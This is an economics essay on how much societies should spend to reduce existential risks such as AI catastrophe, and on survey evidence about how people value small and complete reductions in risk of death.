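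### From $10 million a life to 5% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the official value of a life rather than surveys about catastrophe. Jones multiplies the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a statistical life by a 1% risk of death from AI. This gives $100,000 each, more than annual output per person (about $85,000). But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so it doesn't have to come out of one year's income. If the danger arrives sometime in the next 20 years, spreading the payment over that period gives $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of GDP. This is the value of removing the whole risk, and removing half of it would be worth about half as much.

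Jones supports this with a comparison to Covid. Americans reduced economic activity by about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He argues that if that was reasonable, spending a similar amount could be worthwhile to reduce the risk from AI, which many experts consider at least as large.

The comparison shows that a rich country can give up 4% of its output in an emergency, but it doesn't show what people would pay for safety. The 0.3% is close to the share of Americans who died despite the lost output. The benefit of losing that output was the deaths it prevented, and their number is uncertain. Many people also stayed at home to protect themselves, which is different from agreeing to a tax that protects everyone. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

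He then builds a model to allow for the fact that spending may not work very well. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* · *δ* · *V*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years of consumption. With *η* at 0.01 and *δ* at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

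In the full version of the model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. These figures leave out future generations. Giving them as much total weight as today's population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

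The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending that share of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at that value. The model seems to mix its units, treating the decade as a single period of spending but measuring the value of life in single years of consumption. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With matching units, the first dollar spent under Jones's main assumptions buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so it would be best to spend nothing. The model's other percentages have the same problem, but the $100,000 and the 5% don't depend on it.

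The correction doesn't show that AI safety is a bad investment, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety. The first projects a government funded would probably also be much better value than the average project if it spent a whole year's GDP. In reply, Chevalier questions whether governments apply Jones's value of life in practice, given how little they spend on asteroids, but the effectiveness of AI safety spending matters at least as much.

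In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also conclude that even a small chance of an AI catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. Their model calculates what a hypothetical planner acting in humanity's interest would be willing to pay, so it doesn't measure how much tax an ordinary person would accept.

### Scaling up and adding up

Jones gets $100,000 by assuming that a value of life measured on tiny risks also holds for large ones. The $10 million value comes from wage studies of risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, and he applies it to a risk of 1 in 100. In Hammitt's example, a person with $60,000 would pay at most $48,600 to remove a 1-in-100 risk of dying this year. But if the risk is spread over 20 years, it is only about 1 in 2,000 a year. Payments are still nearly proportional to risk at that size, so Jones's 5% holds up fairly well against this objection.

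He also has to assume that everybody's lives together are worth the sum of what each life is worth alone. That sum may be too low because it covers the deaths but not the loss of humanity's future, which a single worker's death in an accident doesn't threaten. As a guide to what the public would pay, it may be too high if people give each death less weight when more people die.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that when society faces several possible catastrophes, it should not necessarily prevent every one whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test on its own, even if each calculation is correct. Suppose that preventing each of three catastrophes is worth 40% of national income and costs 35%. Each project passes the test, but together they cost more than the country earns. This problem matters much less for programmes that cost a fraction of a percent of income.

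### A programme for present taxpayers

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund whatever measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, using the value of a statistical life to reflect what present citizens would pay for their own safety. They think this alone would justify far more spending than now. Some philosophers want to reduce the risk of extinction mainly for the sake of future generations, but that argument could justify heavy taxes for a tiny reduction in risk, and a government that imposed them would lose voters' support.

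They begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a 17% risk per century, or about 1.85% per decade. By their definition, a global catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

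They then propose a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is

- 0.055% (five ninths of 0.1%, rounded down) × 330 million people = 181,500 lives
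- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

The $7 million value of life and the 7% discount rate are the least favourable official figures they could have chosen. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to people already alive. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think is more likely, and the government uses its central value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

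The result depends on the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so it would be a poor investment if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points. Jones's main assumptions are much more pessimistic. In his model, spending $400 billion, or about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points. The two papers use similar values of life, but their estimates of how much this spending would reduce risk differ by a factor of about 20.

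The pandemic measures have firmer support, which doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. Covid cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley also want governments to count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization would protect hardly anyone now alive, so they have little value in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In a hypothetical case where Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

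### Which number should count?

Sometimes both methods support the same decision. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $120 a year. The Europeans in the first pandemic survey offered an average of about €260 a year per household for a warning system alone, and a median of €120. Even if people would actually pay only a third to a half of what they say, these amounts are not tiny compared with the cost of the package. The methods differ far more in the value they give to safety. At $10 million per life, a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of death is worth $200,000, while the European households offered €264 a year for it.

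The case for using the survey answers is that they concern the project itself. A respondent can consider her children, strangers abroad and her doubts about whether the government will spend the money well, none of which affect the wage she accepts for a dangerous job. She also votes, and a government that raised taxes by 5% of GDP because of Jones's calculation would be asking her for about as much as Himmler's team considered the upper limit of a realistic answer. Shulman and Thornley say they rely on citizens' own willingness to pay, but they infer it from choices about everyday risks, and citizens might refuse to pay if asked about catastrophes directly.

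The official value comes mostly from choices with real consequences, and governments can use it to compare programmes. If a government spent up to $10 million to save a life on the roads but only €13,200 to save one from a pandemic, it could save many more people by moving money from roads to pandemics. The survey payments hardly changed with the size of the benefit, perhaps because people were expressing support for a good cause, so governments can't use them to decide how much protection to buy.

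*Preparing for Future Pandemics*, from the Harvard Center for Health Decision Science, describes a survey in which people in several countries weighed health against economic costs. In every country except the United States, their choices implied a higher value per life than the standard estimate. The low figures from the warning system may therefore be largely due to asking people for a single sum of money.

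The official value seems the better guide to whether a programme is worth its cost, provided each person's risk falls only slightly. Shulman and Thornley's package meets that condition because it would lower an American's risk of death by about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the risks in the wage studies. Survey answers are more useful for judging whether voters would accept the tax, even if people exaggerate what they would pay. None of these payment surveys describes extinction, so neither the survey answers nor the official value includes what people would pay to protect humanity's future.

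## Do people pay more for a larger cut in risk?

The Europeans in the pandemic survey offered to pay almost as much to halve a risk of illness as to remove it. Economists have seen the same pattern for decades when they ask people how much they would pay to reduce their own risk of death. People nearly always offer more for a larger reduction, but much less than proportionally more.

James Hammitt and John Graham of Harvard looked for every contingent valuation study since 1980 that gave respondents a numerical health risk. They found 25, but only 14 showed how payments changed with the size of the cut in risk. *Evaluating Contingent Valuation of Environmental Health Risks* (Hammitt 2000) reports that six of the eight studies about fatal risks found that people would pay significantly more for a larger cut, as did five of the six about non-fatal risks. In all 14, payments rose far less than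 proportionally to the size of the cut.

In one of these studies, from 1985, Michael Jones-Lee and his colleagues asked British people to imagine a bus trip abroad that carried an 8-in-100,000 risk of death. On average, respondents said they would pay £137 to cut the risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to cut it by 7 in 100,000, so a 75% larger cut was worth only 13% more. The median was £50 for both. Of the respondents, 42% gave the same amount twice and 8% offered more for the smaller cut. Dividing the average payment by the cut in risk gives a value of a statistical life of £3.4 million for the smaller cut and £2.2 million for the larger one, although the same people answered both questions.

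Hammitt and Graham also ran their own telephone surveys about air bags, which Krupnick and his co-authors describe in a paper in EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999). Doubling the cut in risk raised payments by 23%. When the starting risk was higher, a 50% larger cut raised payments by only 6%. About a third of respondents (32%) did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000. To help some respondents understand the risks, Hammitt and Graham compared each one to a number of minutes in a year (20 in 100,000 is about 105 minutes), but these respondents' payments followed the size of the cut no more closely than other respondents' did.

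### Dots and ladders

Phaedra Corso then worked with Hammitt and Graham to test whether pictures would do better than words. Between November 1998 and March 1999 they recruited Americans by dialling random telephone numbers, posted each a packet, and rang again to ask about a side-impact air bag. They completed 1,104 interviews. Some respondents heard that the air bag would lower their yearly risk of dying in a crash from 2.5 to 1.5 in 10,000, and others heard that it would lower it from 2 to 1.5 in 10,000, a cut half as large. Each person valued only one of the cuts, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

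One group's packet contained a large sheet with 25,000 dots and a note that 25,000 days is roughly the time from birth to age 70. Two other groups received a "risk ladder", with greater risks on higher rungs and familiar dangers, such as lightning, marked on the scale. The scale was linear for one group and logarithmic for the other. The fourth group received no picture.

| Visual aid | Median payment for the smaller cut | Median payment for the larger cut | Ratio (2 = proportional) |
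|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, conclude that contingent valuation, which asks people how much they would pay, can give valid answers if researchers communicate the risk properly. In their final analysis, the amounts people said they would pay rose significantly with the size of the risk reduction, whichever of three visual aids they were shown. The amounts were consistent with being proportional to the reduction for people shown the dots or the logarithmic ladder.

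The dots lowered the median payment for the smaller cut in risk by $73 and raised it for the larger cut by $50. If the dots produced better answers, people who saw no picture were offering too much for the smaller cut and too little for the larger one.

The ratios are imprecise, though, because each group had fewer than 300 people. Based on the standard errors that Hammitt reports, the true ratio is probably between about 1.3 and 2.9 with the dots, and between about 0.75 and 1.6 without a picture. The difference between these two groups just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the dots may have helped less than they appear to in the table.

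Sund (2009, *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation*) asked people in Sweden to value a lower risk of dying from a cardiac arrest outside hospital, illustrating the risk with either an array of dots or a comparison with the size of a community. The amounts people offered didn't rise with the size of the cut under either method, and with the dots they offered less for the larger cut.

In a Canadian survey, the amounts people said they would pay were also not proportional to the cut in risk. The 930 respondents, residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, answered questions on a computer that explained the risks with pictures and sound. *How Much Will People Pay for Longevity* (Krupnick 2001) reports that their answers implied a value of a statistical life from C$1.2 million to C$3.8 million, depending on the size of the cut. If payments had been proportional, this value would have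 been nearly the same for every cut.

The most encouraging recent result comes from Poland. In *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,299 people to make 12 choices each between two versions of a hypothetical heart drug and no drug. The drugs prevented one, two or four deaths per 1,000 people over ten years and had different yearly prices. Before choosing, respondents studied a grid of 1,000 squares, in which black squares represented deaths, and answered three questions about it.

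The researchers estimated how much more people would pay for a drug that prevents two deaths instead of one, and for a drug that prevents four instead of one. The second improvement prevents three times as many additional deaths, and respondents valued it 2.2 to 2.5 times as much, depending on the range of prices they saw. Their valuations were much closer to proportional than those in the older surveys, and chance could explain the remaining gap (p = 0.09 to 0.27). One reason may be that respondents saw the different cuts side by side, which usually makes people more sensitive to size.

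This comparison starts from the weakest drug, so it leaves out the step from no drug to one that prevents a single death. In the researchers' model, that step added about as much to a drug's average appeal as going from one death prevented to four, and more among people who saw the highest prices. Overall, a drug that prevented four times as many deaths was only about twice as attractive. Some of the appeal added by the first step is reasonable, because every version of the drug also kept people out of hospital. But it could also mean that many respondents mainly wanted a drug and cared less about how well it worked.

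The same problem appears when studies are compared. FEEM's *Which Value of a Statistical Life (VSL) to use in Cost-Benefit Analyses* (2011) describes a meta-analysis of such surveys from around the world, in which the size of the risk change and national income per head were the most important factors explaining why values of a statistical life differed. In theory, the size of the risk change shouldn't matter at all. It mattered less in studies whose respondents were willing to pay significantly more for larger cuts, whether the same people valued both cuts or different people valued each one.

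### Birds and budgets

People also tend to neglect quantity when no probabilities are involved. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups of Americans how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

Critics of the bird study soon pointed out that respondents also read that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cares about the survival of the species rather than about each bird could reasonably treat all three as small losses. Hammitt accepts that there is no clear answer to how much more people should pay for a larger environmental improvement. The standard economic model does give an answer for small cuts in a person's own risk of death, so the bird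 study is less damaging evidence than the air-bag surveys, even though its numbers are more striking.

People have similar trouble with large sums of money. In March 2020, Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022, *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*) asked 392 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a Covid relief measure would address the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger sum was 20 times the smaller one in both cases, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for the individual payments and only about 10 for the national package. The researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of measure aren't equivalent, because a national package pays for much more than cheques to taxpayers.

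Their next experiments avoided this problem. About 400 people saw the costs of eight government programmes and then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a bonus for accuracy. Those who saw the costs per person put an average of 19.2 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 17.9 for those who saw national totals and 14 expected from guessing. In another experiment the researchers replaced dollars with an invented unit, the $20 million cost of the materials in the US Capitol dome, and accuracy rose from 18.3 pairs to 19.9. Smaller numbers therefore seem to help even when the unit is unfamiliar. When people had to fund one of two programmes, they also chose the cheaper one more often if they saw the cost per person (69% of the time) than if they saw the national cost (63%).

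These gains are modest, and the experiments concern programme costs, not lives saved. But voters who struggle to tell $3 billion from $30 billion will probably also struggle to tell a catastrophe that kills 80 million people from one that kills 800 million.

### Some response and an adequate response

The economist Richard Carson and other defenders of contingent valuation reply that most well-designed surveys find some response to size. Hammitt and Graham's own review supports them: payments rose significantly with the size of the risk reduction in 11 of the 14 studies that could test for this. Corso's team reports in the EPA volume that John Loomis and Pierre duVair also found a response when they offered different groups a 25%, 50% or 75% reduction in risk and explained it with a risk ladder or pie charts.

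If people pay more for a larger cut in risk, that is good evidence that survey payments are not meaningless. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, treat some response to size as a necessary condition for valid answers, because people benefit personally from a lower risk of death. But some response is not sufficient, because a survey with enough respondents can detect a 5% rise in payments, which is far too small if the cut in risk has doubled.

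If every doubling of the cut in risk raised payments by 23%, as a doubling did in Hammitt and Graham's air-bag surveys, people would pay only twice as much for a cut ten times as large, and the implied value of a statistical life would fall by four fifths. A researcher could then obtain almost any value by choosing how large a cut to ask about. Official practice is lenient on this point. As one of several signs of quality, OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* records whether a study tests for sensitivity to the size of the cut, but it doesn't exclude studies that don't report such a test.

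Hammitt defends proportionality as a standard even if people don't maximize expected utility, because most other theories of choice under risk also predict nearly proportional payments for small cuts. In rank-dependent utility, for example, people can give a probability more or less weight than it deserves, but as long as that weight changes smoothly with the probability, doubling a small cut still nearly doubles its value.

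The exceptions are theories with thresholds. If a person faces a yearly risk of 28 in 10,000 and treats anything at or below 27 in 10,000 as zero, she will pay for a first cut of 1 in 10,000 and nothing for a second. Hammitt finds this explanation ad hoc. Thresholds could just as easily make people pay nothing for a small cut and a lot for one twice as large, but in the surveys he reviewed, people consistently pay too little extra for the larger cut.

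### Why payments rise so little

The simplest explanation is that people can't tell tiny numbers apart. If 5 in 100,000 and 10 in 100,000 both look very small, people will pay about the same for either cut, and a good picture should correct the mistake. The American results with dots support this explanation, but the Swedish results with dots count against it. In Poland, Zawadzki and colleagues told half the respondents whether they had answered the questions about risk correctly, and this didn't significantly change their valuations. So confusion about numbers is probably part of the problem, but clearer explanations don't reliably remove it.

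Another possibility is that people don't believe the numbers. The economist Kip Viscusi has suggested that respondents combine the stated cut with their own idea of how well the measure works. Someone might already think, for example, that air bags lower the risk by 8 in 100,000, and give that belief as much weight as the survey. If the survey gives the cut as 5 in 100,000, she will assume it is 6.5, and if the survey gives it as 10, she will assume 9. If she pays in proportion to what she believes, she will pay only 38% more when the stated cut doubles. Researchers could test this by asking people afterwards how large a cut they had expected. If disbelief is the cause, payments should be proportional to those expectations.

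In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues argue that the amounts people say they would pay express attitudes rather than prices. In their view, a respondent asked for a dollar amount reports how strongly she feels about a problem, much as she would on a scale from 1 to 7. That feeling depends on what the problem is and hardly at all on how much of it a project would solve.

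In that study, people said how much they would pay to prevent or remedy various threats to health or the environment. Across 16 issues, the average amounts correlated highly with other measures of attitude, including simple ratings of importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans, rather than nature, had caused the harm. This is hard to explain if they were paying only for the benefit, because fixing the same harm brings the same benefit whatever caused it.

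The correlation with ratings of importance is weaker evidence for the attitude theory than it looks, because people who priced each threat carefully would also offer more for the serious ones and rate them as more important. A more informative test would keep the issue the same and vary only how much of it a project solves. The bird study did this, and its results fit the attitude theory well. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade extend the theory to jurors setting punitive damages, who must also turn a strong feeling into a sum of money with little to guide them.

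A related idea is that people pay for the warm glow of contributing to a good cause. A donor may get as much of this feeling from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000. But warm glow can't be the whole explanation, because payments for air bags also barely rose with the size of the risk reduction unless respondents had a visual aid, and someone who buys an air bag for her own car isn't giving to anyone.

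*Determinants of Insensitivity to Quantity in Valuation of Public Goods* (Baron, 1996) reports 11 experiments. The results generally don't fit the theories that people think of payment as a contribution, enjoy a warm glow from giving, or have a fixed budget for each kind of cause. They fit better with the idea that the type of good is more prominent in people's minds than the quantity.

It may still matter whether a survey asks for a donation or a tax. Guagnano, Dietz and Stern (1994), in *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. If warm glow were the main reason people respond so little to the size of the benefit, they should respond more when the payment is described as a tax. But the pandemic warning system was to be funded by a tax, and payments for it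 hardly varied with the benefit.

Finally, people may respond to dread. They may worry about a frightening outcome whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and pay to stop worrying. If so, their payments should depend strongly on how terrible the outcome is and only weakly on its probability. The pandemic survey doesn't fit this pattern, because people offered hardly more to avoid death than to avoid a year of poor health. The vaccine experiment fits it better, because people paid far more in a severe outbreak than in a mild one.

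An experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey (1993) suggests that people react to unlikely dangers in two opposite ways. Participants could bid for insurance against a small chance of losing money. Some ignored the risk and bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. When people split like this, the average bid is close to almost nobody's actual bid. It may also hardly change when the risk does, if some people keep ignoring the danger and the rest already pay as much as they can afford. The participants could only lose money, so fear of death can't explain the high bids, but people might well split in the same way over a danger they dread.

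More than one of these explanations could be true, and different ones may matter for different goods. Confusion about numbers and disbelief seem the most plausible for private safety devices, because people have an obvious interest in the size of the benefit and buying a device gives little moral satisfaction. The attitude theory explains more for birds and other public causes. No single survey has tested all of these explanations.

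### From car crashes to extinction

These surveys all concern accidents, illness, birds or budgets, so they apply to extinction only by analogy. But the risk reductions are of similar size. According to OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, the median reduction used in contingent valuation surveys since 2009 was 1.5 in 10,000 a year. If the risk of extinction is 5% per century, as the median American in Coleman's studies thought, halving it would lower the risk by about 2.5 in 10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 10,000 a year. People who can't distinguish between small cuts in the risk of a car crash will probably have the same difficulty with cuts in these risks.

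Disbelief is likely to be a much bigger problem in surveys about extinction. Car crashes are common enough to count, and most people accept the statistics. There are no such statistics for extinction, so a respondent who reads that a treaty would lower the risk by one percentage point has good reason to rely on her own opinion instead. In the air-bag example, a respondent who gave her prior belief 80% of the weight instead of half would pay only 14% more for twice the stated cut.

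Extinction is also a public and moral issue, so people may answer a question about it by expressing how much they care. If so, the attitude theory predicts that payments will depend more on the cause of the danger than on the size of the cut in risk. For example, people would offer somewhat more to prevent a man-made pandemic than an equally likely and deadly natural one.

Visual aids will be harder to design for extinction risk. For car crashes, each dot on a sheet of 25,000 can stand for a person, and respondents can picture a few people in a crowd dying. Extinction would kill everyone, so each dot would have to stand for a possible future of the whole world, much as in the thought experiment Shulman and Thornley use to defend their estimate. It is unknown whether ordinary respondents would find this clearer than a percentage.

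Questions about extinction might get better answers, because a survey could describe larger changes, such as a fall from 10% to 5% over a century, which people may find easier to grasp than fractions of 1 in 10,000. People may also think harder about the end of humanity than about an optional air bag, though answers to the utopia and long-term versions of Parfit's question suggest that their views on extinction are easy to shift.

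Researchers could test this directly by telling one randomly chosen group that a programme would lower the chance of extinction this century from 5% to 4%, telling another that it would lower it from 5% to 3%, and asking both how much tax they would pay for it. They should also ask how large a reduction people expected, to distinguish those who doubted the stated reduction from those who didn't care about its size. If people answer as they did in the American air-bag surveys without pictures, the second group will offer only about 10% to 25% more than the first.

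## Is removing a risk completely worth more to people than an equal partial cut?

People who hardly distinguish one small cut in risk from another may still care a great deal whether any risk remains. The certainty effect is the tendency to give more weight to a change that makes an outcome certain or impossible than to an equal change between those two extremes.

The standard example is a forced game of Russian roulette in which the player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber revolver. Removing a bullet always lowers the chance of death by one in six. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who credited the example to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, wrote in 1979 that most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. They offered this as an intuition and reported no experiment on it. Under the dead-anyway effect, people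 would instead pay more to go from four to three, because a player who will probably die has less use for money.

### A formula for the extra weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the effect. In their theory, people multiply the badness of a possible loss by a weight that depends on its probability but differs from it. For a single possible loss with probability *p*, the weight is

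*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

If *g* were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median estimate of *g* for losses was 0.69. At that value, unlikely losses get more weight than their probability and likely losses get less. A 5% risk has a weight of 0.111, a 4% risk 0.097, a 1% risk 0.040 and a zero risk 0. Lowering a risk from 5% to 4% therefore reduces its weight by about 0.014. Lowering it from 1% to zero reduces its weight by about 0.040, nearly three times as much, though both cuts are one percentage point.

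| Cut in risk | How much it counts for |
|---|---|
| 5% to 4% | 0.014 |
| 4% to 3% | 0.016 |
| 3% to 2% | 0.018 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.023 |
| 1% to zero | 0.040 |

The formula also fits the roulette example. Going from one bullet to none counts for 0.23, and going from four to three counts for 0.11. The weight falls faster as the risk gets smaller, but it doesn't jump at zero, so lowering a 1% risk to 0.1% counts for 0.031, more than three quarters of the value of removing it completely.

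The 0.69 comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money. The money was hypothetical, and the largest possible loss was $400. When a loss had a probability of 10% or less, 80% of the students' choices were cautious, meaning they would accept a sure loss somewhat larger than the gamble's average loss to avoid the gamble. So the evidence that these students overweighted small chances of loss is fairly solid.

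The figure of 0.040 is less solid, because Tversky and Kahneman describe the formula as a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Their results at 1% are erratic. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the average loss, but considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, which is 3.5 times the average loss.

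For extinction, the formula predicts little beyond the direction of the effect. It doesn't include an estimate of how bad people think extinction is. The students also knew the exact probability of each loss, which nobody knows for extinction.

### Safer insecticide

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, tested this with more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper considered either a $10 insecticide or a $2 toilet bowl cleaner that caused two kinds of injury, such as inhalation poisoning and skin poisoning, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. The shoppers said how much more they would pay for versions that lowered both rates by 5, by 10 or to zero. The differences between these answers show how much they valued each further cut of 5.

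| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

On average, people valued the last cut four to eleven times as much as the second. For a product that prevented two thirds of the injuries, they were willing to pay only 29% to 55% of the extra amount they would pay for one that prevented them all. These averages don't depend on a few extreme answers, because in every group at least 59% of people valued the last cut more than the second, and at most 11% valued it less.

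This pattern is more extreme than Tversky and Kahneman's formula predicts, although risks this small are far outside the range where the formula fits well. Under the formula, the last cut is worth about 1.6 times as much as the second, and the second is worth slightly more than the first. The shoppers valued the second cut at no more than a third of the first. They may have sorted the products into "somewhat safer" and "safe", and paid about the same for anything in the first category. Their reaction to a higher risk fits this explanation. When the number of injuries of each kind rose from 15 to 16, between 62% and 77% found the product too risky to buy at any discount.

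The order of the questions may have exaggerated the effect. The questions about removing a risk completely came first, so a product that removed only a third of it may have looked like a failure by comparison. The payments were also hypothetical.

Viscusi and colleagues suggest three reasons why people value removing a risk completely more than an equal partial cut. First, complete safety ends the anxiety and the effort of thinking about the risk. Second, people may overestimate small risks but judge zero risk correctly, so they think the last cut removes more than it does. Third, people may weight probabilities in the way Tversky and Kahneman describe.

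The researchers doubt that anxiety is the main reason. People who wanted to stop worrying should pay more to remove all of a product's risks together than the sum of what they would pay to remove each one alone. But shoppers without young children offered $3.78 to remove both injury risks from an insecticide, slightly less than the $3.90 total they offered for removing each one separately ($2.05 and $1.85).

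People generally offered more to eliminate one risk than to partly reduce two, even though the partial cuts would have prevented more injuries. The same shoppers offered $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisoning, which prevents 15 injuries per 10,000 bottles, but only $1.37 to reduce each kind of injury by 10, which prevents 20. Across the four groups, shoppers offered more to eliminate one kind of injury than to partly reduce both in seven of the eight comparisons, though sometimes by only a few cents.

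### Two landfills

A budget for public safety often forces a choice between finishing one job and making progress on several. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, put such a choice to American legislators, judges, economists, environmentalists, waste-policy experts and the heads of oil and chemical companies. Landfills in two cities were causing eight cases of cancer a year in the larger city and four in the smaller one. Respondents ranked three plans:

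- halve the cases in both cities, to four and two
- remove all four cases in the smaller city and lower the larger city's from eight to six
- concentrate on the larger city, leaving three cases in each

All three plans prevent six cases. Only 18% of respondents ranked the plan with the complete clean-up first, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance. Other respondents read a version in which this plan prevented only five cases because seven remained in the larger city. Although it was now clearly the worst plan, 42% did not rank it last, including 11% who ranked it first.

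A sizeable minority placed some extra value on complete removal, but only about one in nine thought it was worth an additional case of cancer. Concerns about fairness may have made it less appealing. Both cities began with four cases per million people. Halving the cases in both keeps their residents equally safe, while the complete clean-up removes all the risk from one city and leaves most of it in the other.

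The sample doesn't represent the public, and most people who received the questionnaire didn't return it. Still, the results may matter for policy, because legislators, judges and environmentalists favoured removing a risk completely most often, and economists and waste experts least often. Baron and colleagues suggest this preference helps explain why Superfund, the American clean-up programme, required its sites to be cleaned up completely.

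### When zero really is worth more

Wanting a risk gone completely can be sensible. People can stop worrying about a danger, and stop paying to control it, once they know it is over. After smallpox was eradicated, countries no longer had to vaccinate everyone against it, whereas a disease that is only rare still requires vaccines and monitoring. A ban can also be easier to enforce than a limit, because a single sighting of the banned object proves a violation. These reasons apply less to the insecticide shoppers, because owning a bottle that can't poison anyone only lets them be a little less careful.

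There is another reason to value removing a risk completely when the risk is extinction. If the risk per century, *r*, is constant and any cut is permanent, humanity will last 1/*r* centuries on average. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4% lengthens that from 20 centuries to 25. Lowering it from 2% to 1% lengthens it from 50 to 100, and lowering it from 1% to zero removes the limit. Someone who cares about the distant future should therefore value the last percentage point much more than the first, and by a wider margin than in Tversky and Kahneman's formula.

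That argument works only for permanent cuts in the total risk from all causes. It also gives someone who cares only about people now alive no reason to value eliminating the risk more than an equal partial cut, because cutting this century's risk by one percentage point saves the same number of those people on average, whatever the starting risk.

### Evidence that limits the effect

The European survey about a pandemic warning system is hard to reconcile with a strong certainty effect. Under Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, removing a 4% risk of illness should have been worth 2.8 times as much as halving it, but people offered only about 10% more. They may have stayed close to their first answer, or doubted that any system could lower the risk to zero. Either could easily happen in a survey about extinction too.

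In later experiments, the preference for eliminating a risk completely depended heavily on the task. People showed it more often in abstract tasks than in concrete ones. They found it appropriate when reducing risks in lottery urns, but less so when the risks fell on people, partly because they wanted to be fair. Those who chose zero risk in one task weren't especially likely to choose it in another, so the preference doesn't seem to be a stable personal trait.

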